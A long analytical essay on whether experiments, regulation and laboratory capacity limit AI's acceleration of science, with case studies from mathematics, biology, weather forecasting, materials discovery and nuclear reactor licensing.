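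This matters because mathematicians were already fairly sure the hypothesis was true and wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would contain. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) makes the same point about Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude verified in 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think the code probably has little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They judge OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to be correct but mostly incomprehensible, and most of the papers in the October release to be impenetrable. A team formalising a result about packing spheres found it easier to throw away AI-generated code and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

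People sometimes catch up quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), describes simpler proofs that researchers posted within days of the original. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the Riemann zeta function, which other mathematicians have since built on. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. Explaining a proof also takes reasoning, so better models may do it better. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises clearer papers in future releases.

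A lack of human understanding doesn't yet seem to slow the production of theorems. One paper in the October release proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and four others in the same release cite it. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other results from the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. AI can build on its own work without waiting for people to follow it, but one mistake could then invalidate several results. Human attention already limits how fast people come to understand mathematics, though it mostly doesn't limit how fast they can learn which statements are true.

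### Is it a fair comparison?

Mathematics needs no experiments, and its answers are also easier to check than those in biology. A developer can train a model on mathematics by letting it attempt a problem thousands of times, having software check every attempt, and adjusting the model towards whatever worked. Each check is certain and takes few resources. In drug development, the equivalent result for a new compound takes about five years and is often ambiguous.

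The same feedback helps while the model is working. Without checks, an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step usually makes a mistake somewhere in a hundred-step task. If software catches each mistake as it happens, the agent can redo that step and finish all hundred in about 101 tries on average.

The gap between the fields therefore has two possible explanations. AI may reason about biology as well as it does about mathematics, with the need for experiments slowing progress in biology. Or it may reason better about mathematics because developers could train it so easily there. Williams raises the second possibility when he suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Mathematics would speed up first under either explanation, so the fact that it did is little evidence for one over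 the other.

Theoretical physics gives some evidence that experiments and regulation aren't the only limits on AI's scientific impact. AI agents excel at calculations with a checkable answer but seem much weaker at deciding what to calculate, and there is no easy way to grade that decision. Neither task needs a laboratory or a licence, so those requirements can't directly explain the difference. But the evidence about problem choice is anecdotal, and physicists ultimately need measurements to learn which theories are true.

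The explanations have different consequences for medicine. If AI reasons equally well in every field, a biology laboratory with plenty of equipment and today's best model should already be progressing far faster than its rivals. If it doesn't, cheaper experiments would take longer to help, because developers would first have to train better models on the results. Researchers could test this by asking models and experienced biologists to predict the results of finished but unpublished experiments, and to choose the next experiment. Until somebody does, the record in mathematics is best treated as evidence of what happens when AI has both free experiments and free training data. It probably overstates the effect of removing the experimental bottleneck alone.

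### Theorems and their uses

None of this counts as an effect on the wider world. Leech and colleagues consider the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis an unprecedented advance in number theory, but they give its practical value as "none". It guarantees that some tests for whether a number is prime always work, but engineers already had fast tests that almost never fail. Likewise, an algorithm can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis and still be too slow to use, because the hypothesis is about how running time grows as problems get larger without limit.

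Even a record in a useful subject may change little. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It was the first improvement in that setting for 56 years, but it saves only about 2 per cent of the multiplications.

But a few weeks or months is too short to judge. The RSA encryption system, invented in 1977, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Results about software can be useful much sooner. The kernel that Claude wrote and proved sound is already part of Lean, and it checks all of Mathlib with about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official one.

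## Can AI loosen the constraint that holds it back?

AI can probably ease the laboratory bottleneck by reducing the number of experiments needed and keeping laboratories busier. It can do much less about the need for legal permission or the years that some treatments take to show their effects.

Amodei makes the strongest case that AI can loosen the constraint. He accepts that factors other than intelligence would severely limit powerful AI at first, but expects AI to find more and more ways around them. It might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, build instruments to collect missing data, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He doesn't expect the limits to disappear, so he disagrees with people who make the bottleneck argument mainly about how soon AI can loosen each one.

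### Could biology's best tools have come sooner?

Amodei's evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. He thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers.

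Amodei gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill. Many began as small projects or afterthoughts, so money can't have been the main constraint. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Some could also have come years earlier. He says CRISPR had been known since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but it took another 25 years for people to realise they could edit genes with it.

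The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. In 1987 researchers in Japan noticed odd repeats in the DNA of a bacterium but didn't know their purpose. In 2005 three groups independently noticed that the sequences between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses. This was possible only because other laboratories had sequenced enough viruses by then. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 two groups separately showed that one of its enzymes would cut DNA at a chosen place. Missing data therefore explain a good part of the 25 years. Better reasoning might have shortened the last seven, though researchers spent some of that time on experiments.

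Amodei also chose his examples from successes. A fairer test would take a long list of important tools and measure how long researchers took to combine the necessary ingredients of each once the last one became available. Long gaps would support his argument. If several groups usually finished within months of one another, as with CRISPR, more intelligence would have produced the tools only slightly sooner. The list should also include ideas that seemed equally promising but failed in the laboratory, because cleverer researchers would have had to test those too.

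Ten times as many new tools might not speed up biology tenfold. Suppose such tools drive half of its progress. If the other half doesn't depend on them and continues at the same rate, total progress rises 5.5-fold. If instead each tool needs slow work before anyone can use it, and that work now takes half the total time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 1.8-fold. Amodei reaches tenfold by assuming that the rest of biology's progress mostly follows from the new tools.

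### A new enzyme system in old data

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that several of biology's tools began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. For example, the enzyme used in PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. In spring 2026 Anthropic formed a biology group to see whether AI could make such discoveries more systematically.

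The group got its first result from existing data. It asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input. They found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed evenly spaced repeats resembling those in CRISPR. Anthropic calls the system ART.

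Working out what ART does has been slower. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these made up to 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists hadn't shown that the enzyme is active, and in late October Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown.

People also did more than the 21.5 hours suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the human authors did all the laboratory work and, after the initial search, directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

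Credit for the finding is in dispute, and no public evidence settles it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre calls the two results "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege that Anthropic took his work deliberately, and thinks it more likely that the search drew on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the company suggests. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team can't see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

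The dispute affects how much credit AI deserves for the discovery. If hints from Copenhagen reached the search, 21.5 hours is a poor measure of how long an unaided search would take. If they didn't, agents found in a day something that specialists had needed much longer to notice, although those specialists were also doing other work. Either way, the pattern was already in data that people had collected for other purposes, which supports Amodei's claim that some discoveries in biology can be made by connecting existing facts. The discovery doesn't yet support his claim about tools, because nobody has shown that ART can edit anything.

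Some useful knowledge isn't in any database. According to Anthropic, when a team used Claude to help diagnose rare diseases, Claude's default approach differed substantially from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down each step of the diagnosis and taught Claude the steps, after which it performed well. This kind of missing data is easy to supply because it only requires asking an expert.

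### Choosing better experiments

A scientist may want to run 100 experiments but have money for only ten, an example Fortune (2026) gives in a report on Anthropic's partnerships with two research institutes. Choosing which ten to run is a reasoning task.

Suppose a researcher wants to narrow 1,000 equally likely explanations down to ten using yes-or-no tests. A well-chosen test halves the number that remain, so seven tests are enough. A poor test singles out only a tenth of them, and the answer is usually no, which rules out just that tenth. If every test is this poor and every answer is no, the researcher needs 44 tests.

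But one time in ten, the answer to a poor test is yes, which rules out the other nine tenths of the possibilities at once. On average, poor tests take about 17 rounds. If each round takes a month, choosing good tests saves ten months on average and just over three years in the worst case.

The earlier saving of about a hundredfold came from comparing AI with someone who tests hypotheses one at a time. Few experienced scientists work that way, so AI's advantage over them is probably closer to the two- or sixfold saving in this example. The saving also requires a test that halves the possibilities and uses no more resources than a poor one.

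Google's Co-Scientist, which *Nature* published in May 2026, is the best-known attempt to automate this choice. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, and debate which should rank highest. Google DeepMind (2026) describes one test that had a human baseline. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, wanted existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He asked Co-Scientist for three candidates and picked two himself because they featured prominently in the literature. He tried all five on live human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three reduced the scarring, but neither of his own picks helped.

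This result is encouraging, but the test was very small. If two of the five drugs worked and Co-Scientist had no skill, there would be a 30 per cent chance that both were on its list. In another test, on a form of leukaemia, human experts chose five of the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals for laboratory testing. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells, but there was no comparison with drugs that the experts had picked unaided, and the experts' selection may explain part of the success.

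*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day. Its developer, the nonprofit FutureHouse, went further by having it interpret the results of some kinds of experiment. Robin also proposed follow-up studies, which pointed to new drug targets. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both teams tested largely straightforward hypotheses, of the form "this drug will work for that". According to Nature Asia, both teams expect a scientist to stay involved, and Robin's proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

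Ranking hypotheses remains difficult. DeBardeleben cites a benchmark on which the best automated method was still far from reliable, even though the hypotheses came from published papers. In another study he cites, fine-tuned models produced ideas that a model judged more feasible but less novel. He also warns about choosing experiments one at a time, because each one can look sensible while all of them depend on the same mistaken assumption. An efficient system could then spend a laboratory's whole budget on experiments that build on that assumption. He suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest.

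### Simulation and new instruments

Simulation reduces the number of experiments needed by ruling out poor candidates in advance. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but only two of those fit the instrument's schedule.

The value of such a filter depends mostly on how many bad candidates it lets through. Suppose ten of the 10,000 are good, and the simulation keeps nine. If it also rejects 99 per cent of the bad ones, about 110 candidates remain for the laboratory. If it rejects only 90 per cent, about 1,000 remain. To find out which kind of filter they have, researchers must test some of the candidates it rejected as well as those it kept.

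Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of attempts a drug needs in human trials. He considers this especially important for ageing, which takes decades to observe, and guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important missing tool. AI could quickly suggest a marker through reasoning, but a new treatment has no records yet of people who aged while taking it.

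AI can also help find new biological tools. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes an earlier search that used predicted protein shapes to find unknown relatives of Cas13, a CRISPR enzyme. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, writes in *Arc Discoveries* that a complex computational search found the genetic element behind bridge editing, a newer method. He adds that the institute's discoveries also required strong laboratory work.

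Enzymes are an unusually favourable case because they have already evolved and a laboratory can order the DNA that encodes them. By contrast, a new microscope needs parts, and a new particle accelerator needs land, money and years of construction.

### Laboratories that AI directs

In a closed-loop laboratory, AI chooses an experiment, sends instructions to robots, analyses the results and chooses the next experiment. This removes the time spent waiting for people.

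Shortening the time between experiments helps more when the experiments themselves are short. Suppose a team needs five days between experiments to study the results and set up the next test. If each experiment takes two days, eliminating that gap makes every round 3.5 times as fast. If each experiment takes 30 days because cells have to grow, eliminating the gap makes a round only about 17 per cent faster.

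In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment of this kind. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them in six rounds. The best mixture made the protein for about 40 per cent less than the previous best method. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols. Most of the speed came from testing thousands of mixtures at once, since the model had only six sets of results to learn from.

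Anthropic has published a larger set of comparisons in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target as many drugs do, and people tested them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that when its models worked on all the targets at once in a 48-hour session, 26.7 per cent of Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets, as did 22.6 per cent of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic says 10 to 15 per cent is typical. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

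A laboratory has to test about 37 designs to get ten binders at a success rate of 26.7 per cent, compared with between 67 and 100 at the typical rate. The comparison is loose because the typical rate comes from other campaigns with other targets, but halving the number of tests is a real saving. Each test is no faster, though. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, and this stage still takes weeks.

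A protein that binds its target is also far from being a medicine. Adaptyv Bio considers Claude at least as good as an expert at operating protein-design software, which used to take hours to set up, but says that AI can't yet "solve all diseases".

R&D World quotes Anthropic executive Zubair Jandali as saying that Claude can "run the work" of research and development in the life sciences. In September Amodei said that Claude might one day run laboratory equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today". The two statements are compatible if "the work" means planning and analysis, but they describe very different amounts of automation.

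DeBardeleben expects closed-loop laboratories to be most useful where people can standardise samples, protocols and instruments. They help less with field studies, large facilities or observations that nobody can repeat. Even in a suitable laboratory, somebody may have to prepare a specimen or complete a safety review before the machine can start. He also wants these laboratories to record failed experiments and the conditions in which they failed, so that later systems don't repeat them.

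### Paperwork, patients and rules

AI companies already sell tools for the paperwork around research. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) describes a version of Claude that helps with laboratory protocols and regulatory compliance. Drafting documents is a reasoning task, so AI should be able to do most of it quickly. But this saves limited time because drafting rarely delays a drug. If AI instantly wrote a first trial application that would otherwise take a company three months, the total time to develop a successful drug would fall by about 2 per cent.

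AI has more room to help with recruitment. In the earlier example, 100 hospitals needed ten months to enrol 2,000 people. Software that reads medical records might find twice as many eligible patients, which would cut enrolment to five months if enough of them agreed to take part and the hospitals had enough staff to enrol them.

Better searching for patients can help one trial but may not help all of them. Suppose a rare disease has 1,000 eligible patients and ten companies each want 200. They need 2,000 patients in total, and better searching can't make up the shortfall. If AI leads companies to develop more drugs for the same disease, recruitment could slow down even as each company gets better at finding patients.

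Amodei also expects intelligence to help improve the rules themselves. In the campaign to have bone density accepted in osteoporosis trials, AI could have analysed the old records much faster, but it couldn't have made companies release them. A stronger argument might have sped up the FDA's decision, though a regulator has good reason to be wary of a persuasive case written by a company's own AI.

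### When scarcity attracts investment

A bottleneck also creates a financial reason to relieve it. Suppose a company will pay $10,000 for each new binder and one design in ten works. Testing a design is then worth up to $1,000. If AI raises the success rate to 26.7 per cent, the same test is worth up to $2,670. Laboratories can charge more, so they and their competitors have reason to buy equipment and train staff. Better reasoning thus indirectly increases the supply of experiments.

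Some AI companies are making this kind of investment. Anthropic has built its own laboratory, and SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* describes the company's bet that models combined with laboratory feedback can shorten drug development. But one company's laboratory is weak evidence about total capacity. If several companies compete for the same experienced biologists, at first pay rises and the number of experiments hardly changes. Capacity grows only as new people finish their training and suppliers deliver new machines.

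Money has less effect on legal permission, because a company can't buy an approval, though it can sometimes pay for a faster decision. A 1992 US law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use them to hire reviewers, which helps explain why its reviews became much faster. But Congress had to authorize the fees first, and they didn't reduce the evidence companies had to collect.

A company can pay to shorten a trial's follow-up by enrolling more people when the outcome is rare, but not when it is slow to appear. In the earlier osteoporosis example, a trial with 12,000 people needed almost four years to reach 840 fractures. With 24,000 people, it would need about two years, plus extra time for recruitment, and would cost roughly twice as much. But if a drug causes harm only after five years of use, even a trial with a million people would take five years to reveal it.

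Scarcity also attracts private investors only if they can charge for what they produce. A laboratory can charge for each test, but proof that a marker works, as in the osteoporosis campaign, also helps competitors. Governments and charities may have to pay for such inputs, and they have less reason than companies to respond to rising prices.

### What reasoning cannot supply

DeBardeleben replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made or an institution's authority. He is right about both, but he doesn't say how many measurements a field needs. Biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions for many proteins whose structures nobody has measured, because its earlier predictions of the same kind proved accurate. They still needed the measurements that established where to trust it. In principle, the same could happen with a drug's toxicity or a cell's response. It is much harder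 with a drug's effect on a disease, because comparing each prediction with the outcome may take years.

Authority can also shift. DeBardeleben argues that an institution should remain accountable because an AI agent's future doesn't depend on how it behaves. He would still let agents run low-risk experiments without asking permission, while a separate review decides which results count as evidence. He expects that boundary to move as people learn how reliable the agents are. A laboratory that completes an experiment every two days would have more than 180 results to judge them by after a year, while a team running five-year trials one after another would have two after a decade.

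## What must be true for a bottleneck claim to hold?

A bottleneck claim holds if the input it names limits progress today and nobody can replace that input or get much more of it within the period the claim covers. Many essential inputs fail this test. Weather forecasting needs observations, for example, but AI improved forecasts considerably using observations that forecasters already had.

### Six questions to ask

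1. Which outcome does the claim concern? Jones notes that his model could apply to working out the structure of one protein, developing a drug for one cancer, or lengthening human life. AI can transform the first and barely affect the last. Papers, discoveries, products and better health need different inputs, so a claim about "science" has to specify which of them it means.
2. Is the input scarce at the margin? Ask how much faster progress would be with 10 per cent more of it and no other change. If the answer is "hardly at all", the input is necessary but isn't the bottleneck. A long queue of work waiting for one step is good evidence that the step is scarce.
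3. How much of the cost or calendar time does it take? If a step takes a tenth of the time, eliminating it makes the whole process at most 11 per cent faster. Cost and time need separate answers, because a cheap step can be slow.
4. Can reasoning replace it? A prediction can replace a measurement once people know how often such predictions are right. It can't replace a licence.
5. Can money, reasoning or politics supply more of it, and how soon? A laboratory can buy a furnace in months, while a new law may take years. A claim can therefore be right about 2028 and wrong about 2040.
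6. What binds next? If a laboratory can make ten samples a week and analyse twelve, doubling the number it can make raises its output by only a fifth.

### Common mistakes

Sceptics often mistake a necessary input for the one that limits progress. Drug development requires trials, but it would still require them if companies had too few good compounds to test, and then compounds would be the bottleneck. Sceptics also tend to assume that today's constraint will last for decades, although the FDA cut its review time by more than half after Congress let it charge fees. Some treat a limited effect as no effect, but a field where research can go at most twice as fast could still make 20 years of progress in ten.

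Optimists tend to treat success at one step as success of the whole process, as when people call a newly designed molecule a new medicine. They may also assume that a regulator will change a rule once the evidence is good enough, but the bone-density campaign took seven years after its first submission to the FDA. Some rules also depend on how much risk the public should bear, which evidence alone can't settle.

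### Weather forecasting: enough data and no permission needed

Weather forecasting suits AI better than most fields that study the physical world. Researchers had decades of openly available records to learn from, didn't need a licence to try a new method, and could check each forecast within days.

Forecasters traditionally collect observations, use them to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and run a physics-based model forward from that estimate (Pinnington, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, 2026). AI first took over the last of these three stages. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on reconstructions of past weather. In 2023, GraphCast beat the best operational system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved,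 and the one it hasn't* (2026).

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in February 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that for most variables the AI system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics-based system's, at ranges of up to 15 days. For rain, the improvement amounts to up to a day of extra warning. This is a large step, since by a common rule of thumb forecasts gain about a day per decade. The physics-based system also improved in 2025, making its biggest gain in skill for more than ten years.

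The AI system predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than the physics-based system but tends to underestimate their strength. One likely reason is that it divides the world into squares about 31 kilometres across, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based system, and so averages out some of the strongest winds. *AI and Physics-Based Weather Forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two systems' wind speed forecasts. The physics-based forecasts were more accurate, but statistical corrections removed much of the difference.

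*Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026) describes AI's ability to predict rare weather events as an open question, even though its average skill has clearly improved. Encouragingly, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026) found that certain AI models matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based system on daily rainfall in Hong Kong, especially when the rain was heavy.

Chaos and a shortage of observations both limit weather forecasting, and in 2020 someone could have argued from this that AI would do little to improve it. But a better method got more out of the existing archive, so the shortage of observations can't have been the only thing holding forecasts back. Chaos limits how far ahead a forecast can reach. It still rules out a detailed forecast for a day next year, but it left room for improvement within the first two weeks.

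The starting estimate of the atmosphere may matter more from now on. ECMWF is therefore experimenting with AI that forecasts directly from observations. If that works, the next constraint could be the number and quality of the observations. If the outcome being measured is lives saved rather than accuracy, an extra day of warning helps only when someone uses it to evacuate people.

### New materials: more predictions than laboratories can test

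In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports that about 380,000 of them were theoretically stable, which roughly means that they shouldn't break down into other compounds. Two of GNoME's developers compared the discovery to about 800 years' worth of knowledge, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*.

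That comparison equates prediction with discovery. Laboratories had independently made only 736 of the crystals. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so the success rate of the predictions was unknown. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind said it stood by all its claims.

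A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, first reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, which seemed to show that synthesis could keep up. Leeman and co-authors (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) that about two thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In an ordered crystal each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one two or more elements share some positions at random. Leeman's group considers the ordered and disordered versions different materials even when they have the same formula.

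Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later lowered A-Lab's count to 36 in *Author Correction*, because one compound had been in the training data and the X-ray evidence for four others was inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. So the laboratory was quite good at making its target materials, if one accepts partly disordered versions, but it hadn't shown that it could discover materials.

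According to the corrected figures in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), A-Lab attempted 57 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 310 years to attempt each of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals once, while a hundred such laboratories would need about three years. Nobody needs to make every crystal, but the calculation shows that this shortage is partly due to a lack of money.

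#### The position in 2026

Predicting materials is still much easier than making them. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each by melting its elements together with an electric arc. Only three were new compounds with a predicted structure, a success rate of 9 per cent. A fourth formed a previously unreported structure, but not the predicted one. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted crystal, and many others separated into several compounds.

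Success rates vary widely with the kind of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one study in which 15 of 16 predictions worked for a well-understood chemical family, and another in which none of 15 worked for sulfides and selenides. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues made 7 of 16 targets in three days by first estimating which ones a laboratory could produce, but six of the seven had already appeared in the literature.

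Better reasoning could make many of these experiments unnecessary. An existing model estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely its elements are to mix. It gave nine of the ten disordered compounds a better than even chance of disorder. If the Florida team had skipped every target with a score above 50 per cent, it would have avoided at least 14 of the 34 attempts, kept all three new compounds, and raised its success rate to about 15 per cent, all without new measurements. However, choosing the cut-off after seeing the results overstates how well the filter works, and the filter would have missed most of the compounds that separated.

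AI agents can also plan how to make a material. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, gave Claude access to a database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, Claude rejected one candidate because the reaction to make it would release too little energy, then chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made once, in 2011. Checking a synthesis in the laboratory often takes weeks, and even two weeks is more than 4,600 times as long as Claude took.

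Pires and colleagues write that fast prediction "has moved the slow step" to deciding which compounds are real and how to make them. Materials science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Typical errors in the calculated energies are also about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable, so more calculations of the same kind won't settle the doubtful cases. Choosing how to make a compound also takes practical knowledge. When the researchers ranked possible reactions by the energy released, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic reactions involve substances nobody handles in air.

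The same gap appears in a 2026 benchmark, Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, which tests whether AI models can find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven models found candidates that worked in simulation, and the best averaged four per run. Only one of these candidates had a plausible route to being made. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so that count may be out of date.

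The bottleneck claim therefore holds for new materials at present, but it probably won't hold for decades, because companies can pay for more laboratory capacity. On 1 December, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that uses robotic laboratories run by Lila Sciences, Newsroom America reports. Such laboratories can work day and night but still need people to fix them, as *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes. As robots become more common, the shortage may be of experts who can identify what a robot has made. A-Lab's first claims failed because of problems with this identification.

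Discovering a new compound is much harder to automate than improving a familiar one. A system called Rainbow used four robotic modules to make 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals, adjusting the recipe to get bright, pure light at six chosen energies. It could measure directly whether each batch was better than the last, and nobody had to decide whether the material was new to science.

### Nuclear power: the licence and the building site

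If Amodei is right that regulation or misplaced fear has held nuclear power back, a better reactor designed by AI would face the same obstacle. The benefit of easier licensing depends on whether success means an approved design or a working power station.

Plant Vogtle in Georgia has the most recently completed reactors in the United States. Southern Company applied for a licence in March 2008, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted it in 2012. The two reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Licensing took about four of the 16 years from application to completion, and some site work was done during that period.

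Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* reports that the plant's owners had expected to finish it by 2017 for about $14 billion. The final bill was more than $36.8 billion, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Approving the licence in 18 months would have saved at most two and a half years, while keeping to the original construction schedule would have saved about seven.

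The regulator's fees are a tiny share of Vogtle's cost. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of about 89,000 staff hours for a licence like Vogtle's and 179,000 for certifying a reactor design. At $317 an hour, plus $5 million for contractors on the licence, the two reviews together come to about $90 million, or about 0.25 per cent of Vogtle's cost. Even the most demanding reviews on record would come to only 0.4 per cent.

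But fees are a poor measure of what regulation costs. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) discusses an estimate of $800 million for licensing one advanced reactor, most of which would pay for the company's own development and testing. Any responsible company would do some of that work without a regulator, though probably not all of it.

Regulation can also cause delays that look like construction problems. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft striking the plant, though it acknowledged at the time that the rule wasn't necessary for "adequate protection". ANS's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* argues that the rule forced changes to Vogtle's design after the project's schedule had started, and that the later delays were predictable. This is one author's diagnosis, but it shows why the licence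 date doesn't cleanly separate the regulator's delays from the builder's.

#### Who causes the overruns?

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to separate the causes with a model of American plants completed around 1987. They compared a well-run project, which took 72 months to build, with a typical one, which took 98 months and cost $1.31 billion more in dollars of the time, including interest. They then estimated who caused the difference.

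| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time | Months of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% | 7.2 |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% | 5.0 |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% | 3.4 |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% | 10.4 |

Equipment suppliers caused the most delay but the least extra cost, so the biggest bottleneck depends on whether one wants reactors sooner or cheaper. The regulator caused a substantial part of the extra cost, mainly by forcing builders to redo work, but only about three months of delay.

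The figures depend on assumptions about how competent each group was. They also leave out whatever regulation added to the cost of the well-run plant. Forsyth and colleagues cite an older analysis that attributed most of the rise in capital costs between 1976 and 1987 to "accountability type requirements", which include regulatory reviews, inspections and testing. So 22 per cent is the regulator's estimated share of the overrun, and the regulator's share of the total cost of nuclear power could be quite different.

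#### What faster licensing has changed

American reactor licensing rules have changed quickly since President Trump ordered an overhaul in May 2025. The order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

| Date | Change |
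|---|---|
| March 2026 | A new licensing route, Part 53, frees advanced reactors from seeking exemptions to rules written for water-cooled ones |
| October 2026 | Applicants may use test data from government demonstration reactors |
| October 2026 | Most contested hearings should finish in about a year, and the simplest in six months |
| November 2026 | The independent safety committee concentrates on novel or safety-significant issues |

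Part 53 is the first new set of rules for licensing reactors since 1989 (NRC, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. The old rules weren't permanent, but changing them took more than a persuasive safety analysis. Congress called for a new framework in 2019, and it arrived in 2026, after a second law and a presidential order.

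Some of the reforms save time without asking for less evidence. Contested hearings, for instance, used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review. They will now run alongside it, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet the same standards. But the NRC is also reconsidering its radiation limits, which could change how much risk the rules allow.

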